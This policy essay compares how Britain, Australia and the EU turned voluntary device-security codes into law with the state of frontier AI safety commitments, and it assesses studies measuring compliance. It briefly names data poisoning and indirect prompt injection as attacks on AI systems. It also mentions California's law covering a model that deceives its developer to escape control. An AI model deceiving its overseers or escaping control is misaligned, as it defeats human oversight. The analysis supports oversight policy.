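# When voluntary AI safety codes should become binding: lessons from consumer device security

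## How device security rules became law and where AI codes stand

A voluntary code is a published set of safety or security practices that a company may adopt or drop without legal penalty. Governments often begin with one when a technology is new and write parts of it into law later. Britain published a voluntary code for the security of internet-connected household products in 2018 and brought a short version of it into force as law in 2024. Australia and the European Union have since brought in their own binding rules. The companies that train the most capable AI models have made voluntary safety commitments since 2023, and legislators in the EU, California and New York have turned some of these into legal duties. The device rules are older, so they offer some evidence to legislators deciding which voluntary AI practices to make compulsory, and when.

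### Connected devices and the people who do not own them

A connected device is a consumer product that links to the internet or to a home network. The UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) gives examples including baby monitors, smoke detectors, door locks, cameras, televisions, health trackers and fridges. IoT, short for "Internet of Things", is the industry's name for such products. The code also covers services used with a device, such as the phone app that controls it and the cloud storage that holds its recordings.

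A poorly secured device puts its owner at risk, since a stranger may watch through a camera or open a lock. It can also harm people who have never bought one. An attacker who learns the password shared by every unit of a popular camera can hijack thousands of them and control them as a network, called a botnet. Attackers often use botnets to flood a website with more traffic than it can handle. The cameras keep working, so their owners may not notice.

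Neither the camera's maker nor its buyer loses much from such an attack, so neither has much reason to pay to prevent it. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the sale an externality. The British code's explanatory notes say that a company has a duty of care to third parties whom it may harm by having no proper way to receive reports of security flaws.

### What separates a code, a standard and a law

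In Britain, a ban on shared factory passwords appeared first in a voluntary code, then in a technical standard, and then in a law. The consequence of ignoring it changed along the way. A manufacturer that ignored the code in 2018 risked some embarrassment but no penalty.

A technical standard is a specification that a recognised standards body has agreed through a formal process. Standards are also voluntary, but they gain force when a retailer requires compliance in a contract, a certifier awards a label for meeting them, or a legislator cites them in a law. Finland's communications agency, Traficom, launched a security label for connected devices in November 2019 and bases its criteria on a European standard, according to ETSI (2020). ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a non-profit body with more than 900 member organisations, and it wrote the most important standards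 for both device security and AI. It publishes some texts as a technical specification (TS) and may later upgrade one to a European Standard (EN). The upgrade gives the text more weight and, as ETSI's *A world first* (2026) explains, requires consultation through the national standards bodies of more than thirty European countries.

A law is binding, meaning that a regulator or court can penalise anyone who breaks it. Voluntary codes often use the language of obligation too, which can be misleading. Britain's later code on AI security uses "shall" in many provisions and defines it as a requirement "for the voluntary Code". A company must meet these provisions before it can honestly say that it follows the code, but they do not oblige it to follow the code.

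### Devices: from a British code to binding rules

The British government reviewed the security of connected devices from December 2016 to February 2018 with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state's technical authority on the subject. The review began two months after an attack by the Mirai botnet. Officials wanted to deal both with the harm to owners and with large attacks on the wider economy, as the UK government's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020) recounts. They consulted more than 100 companies, academics, consumer groups and foreign governments. On 7 March 2018 they published a draft code, which aimed to move the burden of security from consumers to manufacturers, and on 14 October 2018 the final version. Its thirteen guidelines are, in brief:

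1. No default passwords: each device has its own password, and a reset never returns it to a shared one.
2. A vulnerability disclosure policy: the company publishes a contact point for people who find security flaws and acts on their reports in good time.
3. Software updates: the company can patch the device securely and states the minimum period for which it will do so.
4. Secure storage of passwords, encryption keys and similar data, with no passwords written permanently into the software.
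5. Secure communication, including encryption of sensitive data in transit.
6. A small attack surface: the device runs no services and opens no ports (network entry points) that it does not need.
7. Software integrity: the device checks that nobody has altered its software and raises an alert if somebody has.
8. Protection of personal data in line with data protection law.
9. Resilience to network and power outages.
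10. Monitoring of telemetry, the usage data that devices send back, for signs of an attack.
11. Easy deletion of personal data, for example before the owner sells the device.
12. Easy installation and maintenance.
13. Validation of input data, so that malformed data cannot subvert the system.

The government put the guidelines on passwords, vulnerability disclosure and updates first because it expected action on them to bring the largest security benefits in the short term. Most of the guidelines describe an outcome and leave the method to the company.

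ETSI then turned the code into a standard. In February 2019 it released TS 103 645, a security baseline for consumer devices worldwide (ETSI, 2019). The fuller European Standard, EN 303 645, followed in June 2020 with thirteen security provisions and five more on data protection. Manufacturers and consumer organisations took part in this international work, which was finished before any British statute made the guidelines compulsory.

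The British government decided to legislate without waiting for the European Standard. It consulted in May and June 2019 on making the most important requirements mandatory, and in January 2020 it told Parliament that it had previously encouraged a voluntary approach but that "decisive action" was now necessary. It chose to start with the top three guidelines and add others "as and when appropriate". The resulting law, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act, received Royal Assent on 6 December 2022, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). Regulations in 2023 supplied the detail.

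Manufacturers, importers and retailers have had to comply with the PSTI regime since 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the final code was published in 2018. The UK government's *Regulations* guidance traces the regime's three security requirements to the top three guidelines in that code. The other ten remained voluntary under the regime, although guideline 8 largely restates duties that companies already had under data protection law.

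California's governor signed Senate Bill 327 on 28 September 2018, about two weeks before Britain published its final code and several months before ETSI had a standard. The law took effect on 1 January 2020 and was the first by a US state expressly on the security of connected devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Governor Signs First Internet of Things Law* (2018). The California Legislature's *CA SB327* requires manufacturers to fit "a reasonable security feature or features". A legislature can evidently act without a voluntary code to copy, though California imposed only a general duty of reasonableness.

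Australia's rules are closer to Britain's. The Department of Home Affairs' *Security Standards for Smart Devices* covers the same three subjects: passwords, the reporting of security flaws, and how long devices will receive updates. The rules took effect on 4 March 2026 after a twelve-month transition and apply only to devices made on or after that date.

The European Union first used an existing law, the Radio Equipment Directive of 2014, which sets conditions for selling wireless products. The directive included requirements on network protection, privacy and fraud that had not yet been applied. In October 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted a regulation applying them to certain kinds of equipment from 1 August 2025. The EU then passed a much broader law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, and since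 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The Act will apply in full from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timetable. The radio-equipment rules lapse that day under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026), because the newer Act contains everything they require.

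### Frontier AI: from commitments to the first statutes

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though the exact definition varies between laws. The first code for such companies came from the White House, which announced on 21 July 2023 that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments. The companies promised to test models for dangerous behaviour before release, with help from outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, which is close to guideline 2 of the device code. The other commitments covered helping users recognise AI-generated content, reporting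 publicly on what each model can and cannot do, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as disease and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September. The signatories intended to keep these commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

The next code, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was more specific. The British and South Korean governments organised it, and sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025.

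A safety framework is a frontier developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer sets thresholds in advance. For biological weapons, a typical case, the threshold might be that a model could give someone with basic scientific training substantial help in producing a dangerous pathogen. The developer tests its models against the thresholds during development and before release. If a model reaches one, the developer has to add the safeguards set out in the framework, such as filters on the model's answers and tighter protection of its weights. In Seoul the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments.

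The comparison with devices is imperfect here, because a ban on default passwords sets the same requirement for every manufacturer, while the Seoul commitments ask each company to follow its own safety framework. Two companies can both do so and still accept quite different risks. A legislator who wants to make the commitments binding therefore has to decide whether to hold each company to its own framework or write a common minimum.

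The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a partial step towards a common minimum. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency chapter covers documentation of models, and its copyright chapter covers respect for copyright in training. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Its signatories commit to writing a safety framework, assessing specified risks before release, giving outside evaluators a role, securing their models and reporting serious incidents. The specified risks include loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, and help with chemical and biological weapons.

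The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, like the codes of 2023 and 2024, but it is backed by law. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Signing the code gives providers a recognised way to show that they meet these duties, which they otherwise have to show by other means.

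Two American states followed with statutes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) repeated an election promise to set binding requirements for "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. These would build on the commitments companies made at the Bletchley Park summit and later in Seoul.

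SB 53 took effect less than two and a half years after the White House commitments. Britain took more than twice as long to move from a voluntary code to binding rules for devices. When Parliament passed the PSTI Act, EN 303 645 had been available for more than two years, so legislators could take requirements from a standard that an international body had already debated. The first frontier AI laws had no comparable standard for safety frameworks to draw on.

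### Britain repeats the device route for AI security

Britain is following almost the same steps for the cyber security of AI systems, which means protecting them from attackers, as it did for consumer devices. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which opened in May 2024, covered frontier models but expressly left out wider questions of safety and the cyber threats that come from AI. It cited the PSTI Act, and the 2018 code on which the Act built, as an example of the government's approach, and it proposed the same first steps, a voluntary code and then a global standard through ETSI.

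The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Like the device code, it has thirteen principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal. Under the code, organisations should train staff about threats, design systems with security in mind, assess and manage risks, and make sure humans can oversee the systems. They should also track assets, secure infrastructure and suppliers, document data and models, and test systems before release. The remaining principles cover communication with users, security updates, monitoring, and the safe disposal of data and models.

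Some of the threats are specific to AI. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will later read. Other provisions resemble those for consumer devices. Developers are to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and provide security updates, two of the three subjects that Britain made binding for devices.

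Of the 116 people and organisations that answered the UK government's question about introducing a code followed by a standard, 80% agreed with the approach and 11% disagreed. Some of those who disagreed wanted mandatory requirements immediately. The government acknowledged their view but decided to concentrate on the standard for the time being. The consultation measured opinion only among those who chose to reply, many of them trade bodies and security professionals, so it is weak evidence on whether companies would follow a voluntary code.

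ETSI first published the text as a specification, TS 104 223, with a guide to implementation, and then upgraded it to a European Standard, EN 304 223. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) noted that the upgraded version came out in December 2025, and ETSI (2026) announced it on 14 January. It keeps the thirteen-principle structure and covers generative AI.

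The ETSI standard remains voluntary. ETSI says it helps with meeting the security provisions of the EU's AI Act, particularly for high-risk systems. But when the Estonian standards body adopted the text at the end of December 2025, its catalogue entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), did not list the standard under any directive or regulation. The standard grew out of Britain's own code, which the government had undertaken to update to match ETSI's text. techUK expected the update soon, but in May 2026 the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) page still showed no change since publication.

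AI security in Britain is roughly where device security was in the summer of 2020, with a code and a European Standard in place and no statute. But by then the government had already announced that it would legislate on devices, whereas it has set aside calls for mandatory rules on AI security.

Parts of the frontier AI safety codes already bind developers in the EU and California, so legislators today start from a mix of voluntary commitments and legal duties. They still have to settle which other parts should become binding and what evidence would be enough to justify that. The British government's case for a device security law rested heavily on evidence of how many manufacturers had followed the voluntary code.

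## Measuring whether device makers followed the voluntary code

A voluntary code gives a government no power to demand records from companies, so British officials had to judge manufacturers by what outsiders could see. They drew on public pledges, product tests, user manuals and company websites. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which had published the code, brought the results together in *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), the official estimate of the device law's costs and benefits.

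Several organisations gathered this evidence for their own purposes, but together their work provides a method that another government could copy. Officials would pick practices that people outside the company can observe, check them every year across a sample of the market, and compare the results with what companies have promised.

The code's top three guidelines suit this method. A tester can try a factory password such as "admin", and companies have to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and tell customers how long they will provide updates. Most of the other ten are harder to check. Somebody has to take a camera or its software apart to find out whether it stores its encryption keys safely. Testers can only partly check even the top three this way. For example, the code expects companies to act on reported flaws in good time, which nobody can confirm by reading a website.

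### Three pledges

By 2021 three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow the code. DCMS had identified 170 UK manufacturers that the law would affect, so it put voluntary adoption at 1.8%. HP and Centrica Hive, which sells smart heating controls, pledged first, and the UK government called their pledges "a welcome first step". The third was apparently geo, which makes home energy monitors.

The pledges varied in strength. The UK government's *Pledges from industry to implement the Code of Practice for Consumer IoT* (2018) records geo's promise that all its present and future devices, apps and services would fully follow the guidelines. HP promised this only for its smart printers, by 2021 and "where possible". Centrica Hive's pledge covered new devices designed and made from January 2021, according to Computerworld's *UK govt launches code of practice for connected devices*. The HP and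 Centrica Hive pledges fell due about a year after the government announced that it would legislate.

The 1.8% is a rough figure. HP is an American company that sells worldwide, so dividing by the number of UK manufacturers mixes two populations. DCMS also used a lower estimate of 69 manufacturers, which would raise the share to 4.3%. Pledges are also a poor measure of compliance, because a company can follow the code without announcing it, perhaps to avoid criticism if it falls short, or make the announcement and change nothing. The count does show that very few companies were willing to commit publicly.

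### Tests, manuals and websites

Which?, a British consumer organisation, gave DCMS its data on 253 connected products from October 2019 to January 2021. It had found default passwords in 25 of them (9.9%), including wireless cameras, smart plugs, doorbells, routers and printers. Only four products (1.6%) came with clear information on how long they would receive security updates, even counting statements that covered a whole brand.

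This is the most direct evidence of the state of the market, but the 253 products were not a random sample. Some came from Which?'s regular test programme and others from its investigations. Investigators tend to look where they expect problems, which would raise the failure rate. Regular testing tends to favour brands that shoppers already know, which would probably lower it.

Blythe, Sombatruang and Johnson (2019), in *What security features and crime prevention advice is communicated...*, used only manuals and support pages to identify the security features of 270 devices from 220 manufacturers, then mapped those features to the British code. On average, the documents discussed about four features. According to DCMS, 4.7% of the devices had a default password stated in the manual, and none came with any indication of how long security updates would last.

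For 48% of the devices, the manuals did not make clear whether there was a default password. The 4.7% is therefore a minimum, and the true share could be as high as 53%. Among the devices whose manuals did make this clear, about 9% had a default password, close to the Which? result. But as DCMS acknowledged, the devices all came from one UK retailer and from well-known brands. Cheap products from little-known makers, which many people buy through online marketplaces, were largely missing.

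Only the figures on vulnerability disclosure came from a yearly survey. For the IoT Security Foundation's *2020 Progress Report Consumer IoT and Vulnerability Disclosure* (2020), researchers rechecked the product websites they had examined a year earlier. Because they looked at the same companies, a change in the result was unlikely to come from the sample. The researchers checked for policies themselves, although DCMS wrote that manufacturers "reported" having one, which suggests a questionnaire.

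The IoT Security Foundation surveyed about 330 manufacturers worldwide and found that about 10% had a policy for reporting security flaws in 2018 and 13% in 2019. The share was 18.9% in the 2020 survey. The foundation also looked for security.txt, a file at a standard address on a company's website that tells people where to report a flaw. A program can check for this file automatically, so a government could monitor this practice across a whole industry at very little cost.

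### How DCMS arrived at 0.27%

DCMS also needed to know how many products already met all three priority requirements, because buyers of those products would gain nothing from the law. It had no data on a single set of products tested for all three, so it combined checks by Which? on passwords and update periods with the disclosure figure from the survey of companies. It estimated that 0.27% of products complied. DCMS used this figure both as its measure of current compliance and as the worst case for how many products would carry a voluntary security label.

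In a footnote, DCMS explains that it took the probability that a product picked at random from the Which? sample met the password and update requirements, and that it also met the disclosure requirement. It does not spell out the calculation. Multiplying the three separate pass rates (90.1% for passwords, 1.6% for update periods and 18.9% for disclosure policies) gives the published figure:

0.901 × 0.016 × 0.189 ≈ 0.0027, or 0.27%

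The other plausible method does not reproduce DCMS's figure. DCMS could have taken the share of Which? products that met both the password and the update requirement, and multiplied it by 18.9%. Only four products had a clear update period, so at most four of the 253 could have met both. Four products would give 0.30%, and three would give 0.22%. DCMS therefore almost certainly multiplied all three rates.

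Multiplying the rates for the three practices assumes that they are independent, so that a product with a stated update period is no more likely than any other to come from a company with a disclosure policy. That is hard to believe, because a company that takes one of these steps probably takes security more seriously in general. The compliance rate in the sample could be anywhere from zero to 1.6%, which is nearly six times the official estimate. It would be 1.6% if all four products with a stated update period also met the other two requirements, and it could not be higher because a product has to meet every requirement to count.

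The sample was also small. The 0.27% amounts to less than one product out of 253. Even if Which? had chosen its products at random, finding four with a clear update period would be consistent with a true share of about 0.4% to 4%.

None of this makes the voluntary code a success, because even a 4% compliance rate would mean that nearly every product failed at least one of the three requirements. It would matter more if a legislator had made a particular compliance rate the trigger for a law. Then somebody would have to test the same representative sample of the market against every requirement.

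### Missing documents and insecure products

A product can fall short of the three requirements without being easy to attack. A camera with a unique password and regular updates still fails if its maker never states how long the updates will continue. Missing update periods explain most of the very low compliance rate. About 90% of the products in the Which? sample passed on default passwords, the failure that most directly lets an attacker in. DCMS assumed that replacing any non-compliant product with a compliant one would give the buyer the same gain in protection, though it acknowledged that the real gain would depend on the old product.

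The missing documents still matter, partly because a company without a public disclosure policy was not following guideline 2 of the code, however good its engineers were. Lacking a policy can also leave a flaw unrepaired. DCMS describes how Pen Test Partners, a security company, found that attackers could obtain the phone numbers and locations of children wearing a brand of smartwatch. Pen Test Partners could not reach the manufacturer to report this. It then found similar flaws in other models, and the watches had about a million users worldwide.

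Undocumented features are also of limited use to owners. *Easier Said Than Done* (2023) compared official security advice with the materials for a selection of devices. The advice assumed features that the researchers could not find evidence of on every device. The paper recommends that manufacturers declare which security features a product has and explain how they work.

Default passwords were a minority practice by 2019, but a minority of a large market can be enough for a botnet. The October 2016 attack on the internet company Dyn, which took Twitter and Netflix offline, used around 100,000 devices by Dyn's count. DCMS forecast that people in the UK would acquire about 26 million new connected products in 2022, including smartphones, and 100,000 is less than 0.5% of that total. Harm to third parties therefore depends more on the number of insecure devices than on the percentage of products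 that comply. Surveys of new products also miss older ones, which owners often keep, resell or give to friends and relatives.

*Superspreaders* (2021) measured security more directly. For two months, the researchers watched a block of unused internet addresses, which ordinary devices have no reason to contact. Devices infected with Mirai scanned these addresses in a recognisable pattern. The researchers immediately scanned each infected device back and tried to identify its manufacturer from its replies. They concentrated on the networks of 355 internet providers in 68 countries. This method counts devices that attackers have actually taken over, but only after it has happened.

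Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán (2026), in *Time Will Tell*, used several years of expert tests by a European consumer association to ask whether newer cameras, printers and smart speakers had better security and privacy features than older ones. Repeated tests can detect improvements that never appear in a manual. But testing costs more than reading websites, and the study covers only three types of device.

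### Deciding that change was too slow

When the government announced in January 2020 that it would legislate, it had little published evidence of how companies had responded to the code. In the foreword to the announcement, the minister cited a 2018 review in which over 90% of 331 manufacturers supplying the UK market had no comprehensive vulnerability disclosure programme. But the code came out that same year, so the review mainly described the starting point. The follow-up survey did not appear until March 2020, and Which? was still collecting its data.

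In 2021 DCMS wrote that "insufficient progress" had confirmed its view that the market would not solve the problem without regulation. It did not expect voluntary adoption to rise much, because manufacturers had little incentive to spend money on security.

The share of manufacturers with a disclosure policy nearly doubled between 2018 and 2020. If it had kept rising by the same number of percentage points a year, half of manufacturers would have had a policy by about 2027, or by about 2023 if it had kept growing at the same proportional rate. Three annual figures are too few to show which projection was better. They also do not show what the code achieved by itself, since the government had been consulting on a law since May 2019 and some companies may have been preparing for it.

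The government's National Cyber Security Strategy, published in November 2016, aimed for most online products and services coming into use to be "secure by default" by 2021. It is not obvious how to measure that. The products that Which? examined easily met the target if judged on passwords alone, but fell far short if judged on all three priority requirements. A government that wants to use a compliance rate as a trigger would do better to choose the measure and the deadline when it publishes the code, because otherwise both sides can pick the figure that suits them after seeing the results.

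### Australia asks the manufacturers

Australia published its own voluntary code, with thirteen principles, on 3 September 2020 and evaluated it about six months later. Officials contacted companies directly instead of relying on publicly available evidence. The Department of Home Affairs' 2021 discussion paper, *Strengthening Australia's cyber security regulations and incentives*, reports that they engaged 70 companies that made or sold connected devices and interviewed 13 in depth.

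Most of the 13 companies said they were strongly committed to security and believed they complied with the code. Yet most had no vulnerability disclosure policy, which the Department of Home Affairs regarded as one of the code's cheapest and most important recommendations. A questionnaire asking companies whether they followed the code would have suggested much higher compliance than a check of their websites.

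The interviews also help explain the gap. Many companies found the principles too general to turn into instructions for engineers and preferred an international technical standard. Many also relied on their suppliers to meet security standards but could not describe an established process for checking this. Some of the non-compliance therefore came from confusion about what the code required or who was responsible for it, rather than a decision to ignore it. A clearer standard might prevent some of this non-compliance without a law.

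Thirteen companies, about 5% of the Australian market by the officials' estimate, are too few to give a reliable compliance rate, and six months is a short time to change a product. The Department of Home Affairs said the sample was not representative. Eight of the 13 were large businesses, and companies that agree to a long interview about security are probably more interested in it than most. That bias should have made the code look more successful, so the missing disclosure policies are stronger evidence of poor compliance.

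Officials found it very difficult to engage makers of low-cost devices. The Department of Home Affairs concluded that the voluntary code had probably had less effect on these makers, and noted that they can have less reputation to protect. In its discussion paper, the department also considered a mandatory standard, less than a year after the voluntary code came out.

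## Measuring whether frontier AI developers keep voluntary commitments

Frontier developers are in one way easier to check than device makers because there are so few of them. A researcher can read every safety document that twenty companies publish, whereas nobody could test every camera on sale. But much of what AI companies have promised happens on their own premises, and a tester cannot buy a product and take it apart to see whether they have done it.

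Several groups have tried to measure compliance anyway, using roughly the method that worked for devices. They turn each promise into questions they can answer from public evidence, then check each company.

### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators worded as in the original text. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

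The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Part of that gap exists because some signatories largely do not develop models. They have few or no model weights to protect, yet they scored zero for not showing how they protect them. By contrast, companies that made no audio or image models received full marks on watermarking, which raised the average for that commitment from 84% among the eight companies that made such models to 92% across all sixteen.

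A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could score zero on a commitment it had kept. The 53% is therefore a better measure of disclosure than of conduct. Other scores were generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

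Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of this uncertainty, because the White House created no way to monitor them. They recommend that companies report, six months after making each commitment, what they have done to meet it. Their scores are now almost two years old, and nobody appears to have scored the companies again with the same indicators.

### Counting published safety frameworks

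The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company promised a specific document by a set date. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more companies had joined by February 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and tracks developers' safety policies, counts sixteen original signatories and four later ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a policy.

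The other eight appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Adoption is therefore 12 out of 20, or 60%.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test to the original sixteen companies when the deadline arrived in February 2025, and got a worse result. It found that most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the pledge. A company that had published a framework on its website could still fail this test if the framework left out something the pledge required.

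The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by independent experts, found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. The Seoul deadline probably contributed, but the prospect of binding rules may have too, as with device makers.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a summary of the same findings, adds that implementation of published frameworks "can be mixed". CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, summarizes the main 2026 edition of the expert report in *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. According to that summary, pre-release tests do not always predict how a model will behave in use, and developers often keep important information to themselves. A company could therefore follow its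 framework fully and still release a dangerous model.

### Grading what the frameworks contain

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then assigned the grades.

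Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Five companies had published safety frameworks, and their grades in that area ranged from a B- for Anthropic to a D for xAI.

The reviewers' criticisms of the frameworks are more useful to a legislator than the grades. Few companies state their thresholds in numbers, so it is unclear which test results would require them to add safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's internal safety advisory group. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision on whether to release a model. Frameworks like these require so little that outsiders will rarely catch a company breaching one.

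OpenAI's C from the institute doesn't contradict its 83% from Wang and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that a company had done what it promised. The institute's reviewers judged whether a company's practices were good enough, so a company could fully keep a weak promise and still get a low grade. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, so another panel might grade the same evidence differently. One indicator is whether companies have endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a policy position rather than a safety practice.

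The index is therefore most valuable as a collection of evidence for deciding whether companies keep their commitments. Legislators should be wary of writing "an average grade below C" into law.

### Promises unkept, broken and rewritten

A single compliance rate would count a company that never published a framework the same as one that published a framework and ignored it. It would also miss companies that weaken a promise before it constrains them. These failures need different remedies, and there are recent examples of each.

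Mistral, the leading French developer, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to publish a framework. In June 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from the company. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the index contains no explanation from the company. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it also signed the EU code of practice, whose signatories commit to writing one, but that would not fulfil its Seoul promise. A simple legal duty to publish would deal with this kind of failure.

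The best-known alleged breach concerns Google, which promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. On 25 March 2025, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public. It did not publish the model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, until 16 April. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments as well.

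Google had described the March release as experimental when asked about the missing document. In response to the letter, it said that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through safety checks, including by outside testers. The dispute is hard to settle because neither set of commitments includes a deadline for publishing a report. Google's critics have the stronger argument on substance, since a report on a model's dangers is most useful before the public can use the model. A rule requiring the report to appear no later than the model would have left much less to dispute, provided it also covered experimental releases.

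Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the clearest example of a rewritten promise. It originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced binding commitments of this kind with industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful competitors continued.

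That argument has some force, but it also supports a rule that binds competitors. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

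AI companies own their safety frameworks and can rewrite them, a problem that device regulators barely had. The British government owned the text of its device code, so a manufacturer could ignore guideline 1 but could not edit it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from version 3.0 onwards. Many revisions are harmless, and some are improvements, but a company can keep a perfect compliance record by lowering a requirement just before its models reach it. Anyone measuring compliance therefore has to keep the old versions and record what each revision removed.

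### Evidence that companies act on their commitments

The leading developers publish a great deal about their models. All sixteen companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, and fifteen described uses for which their models were unsuitable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind document their tests for dangerous capabilities, usually in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI also report regularly on criminals and state-backed groups caught misusing their models. Very few device makers published anything comparable under the British code.

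Companies also sometimes accept a commercial cost. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest cybersecurity capabilities. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Withholding a capability from paying customers is better evidence than a promise to do so, although the cautious release may also have reassured governments and investors.

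Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December saying that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while its researchers were testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods, and Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they have restricted access to the research.

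This is close to what both companies promised the White House in 2023. Wang and colleagues also gave only Anthropic and OpenAI the point for sharing information with government, because both had signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

The two companies acted responsibly in making this report, but another company might not have made one. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents or dangerous capabilities. California's law probably would not have required this report either. It covers incidents that involve physical harm, a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control, and the companies described none of these.

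The episode also shows that outsiders can check little when the subject is sensitive. The companies say only that they made their discoveries in "recent months", so the public cannot tell how promptly they reported them. There are good reasons to keep a flaw secret when attackers could exploit it, but the secrecy means that the evidence for the best example of a kept commitment comes largely from the companies and the government they informed.

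### What outsiders can and cannot check

Some commitments leave far more public evidence than others. The table shows what an outsider can look for and what the studies found.

| Commitment | What an outsider can check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it exists, its date and any changes | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories (METR) |
| Report what a model can do | Whether a report exists and when it appeared | 16 of 16 companies (Wang and colleagues) |
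| Reward outsiders who find flaws | The published terms of the reward scheme | Average of 34%, with eight companies at zero (Wang and colleagues) |
| Share information with government | Announced agreements, but seldom what companies share | 2 of 16 companies (Wang and colleagues) |
| Protect model weights | General descriptions of security | Average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero (Wang and colleagues) |
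| Pause if risks are too high | The written promise, until a model reaches the threshold | Four companies weakened or dropped it (Future of Life Institute) |

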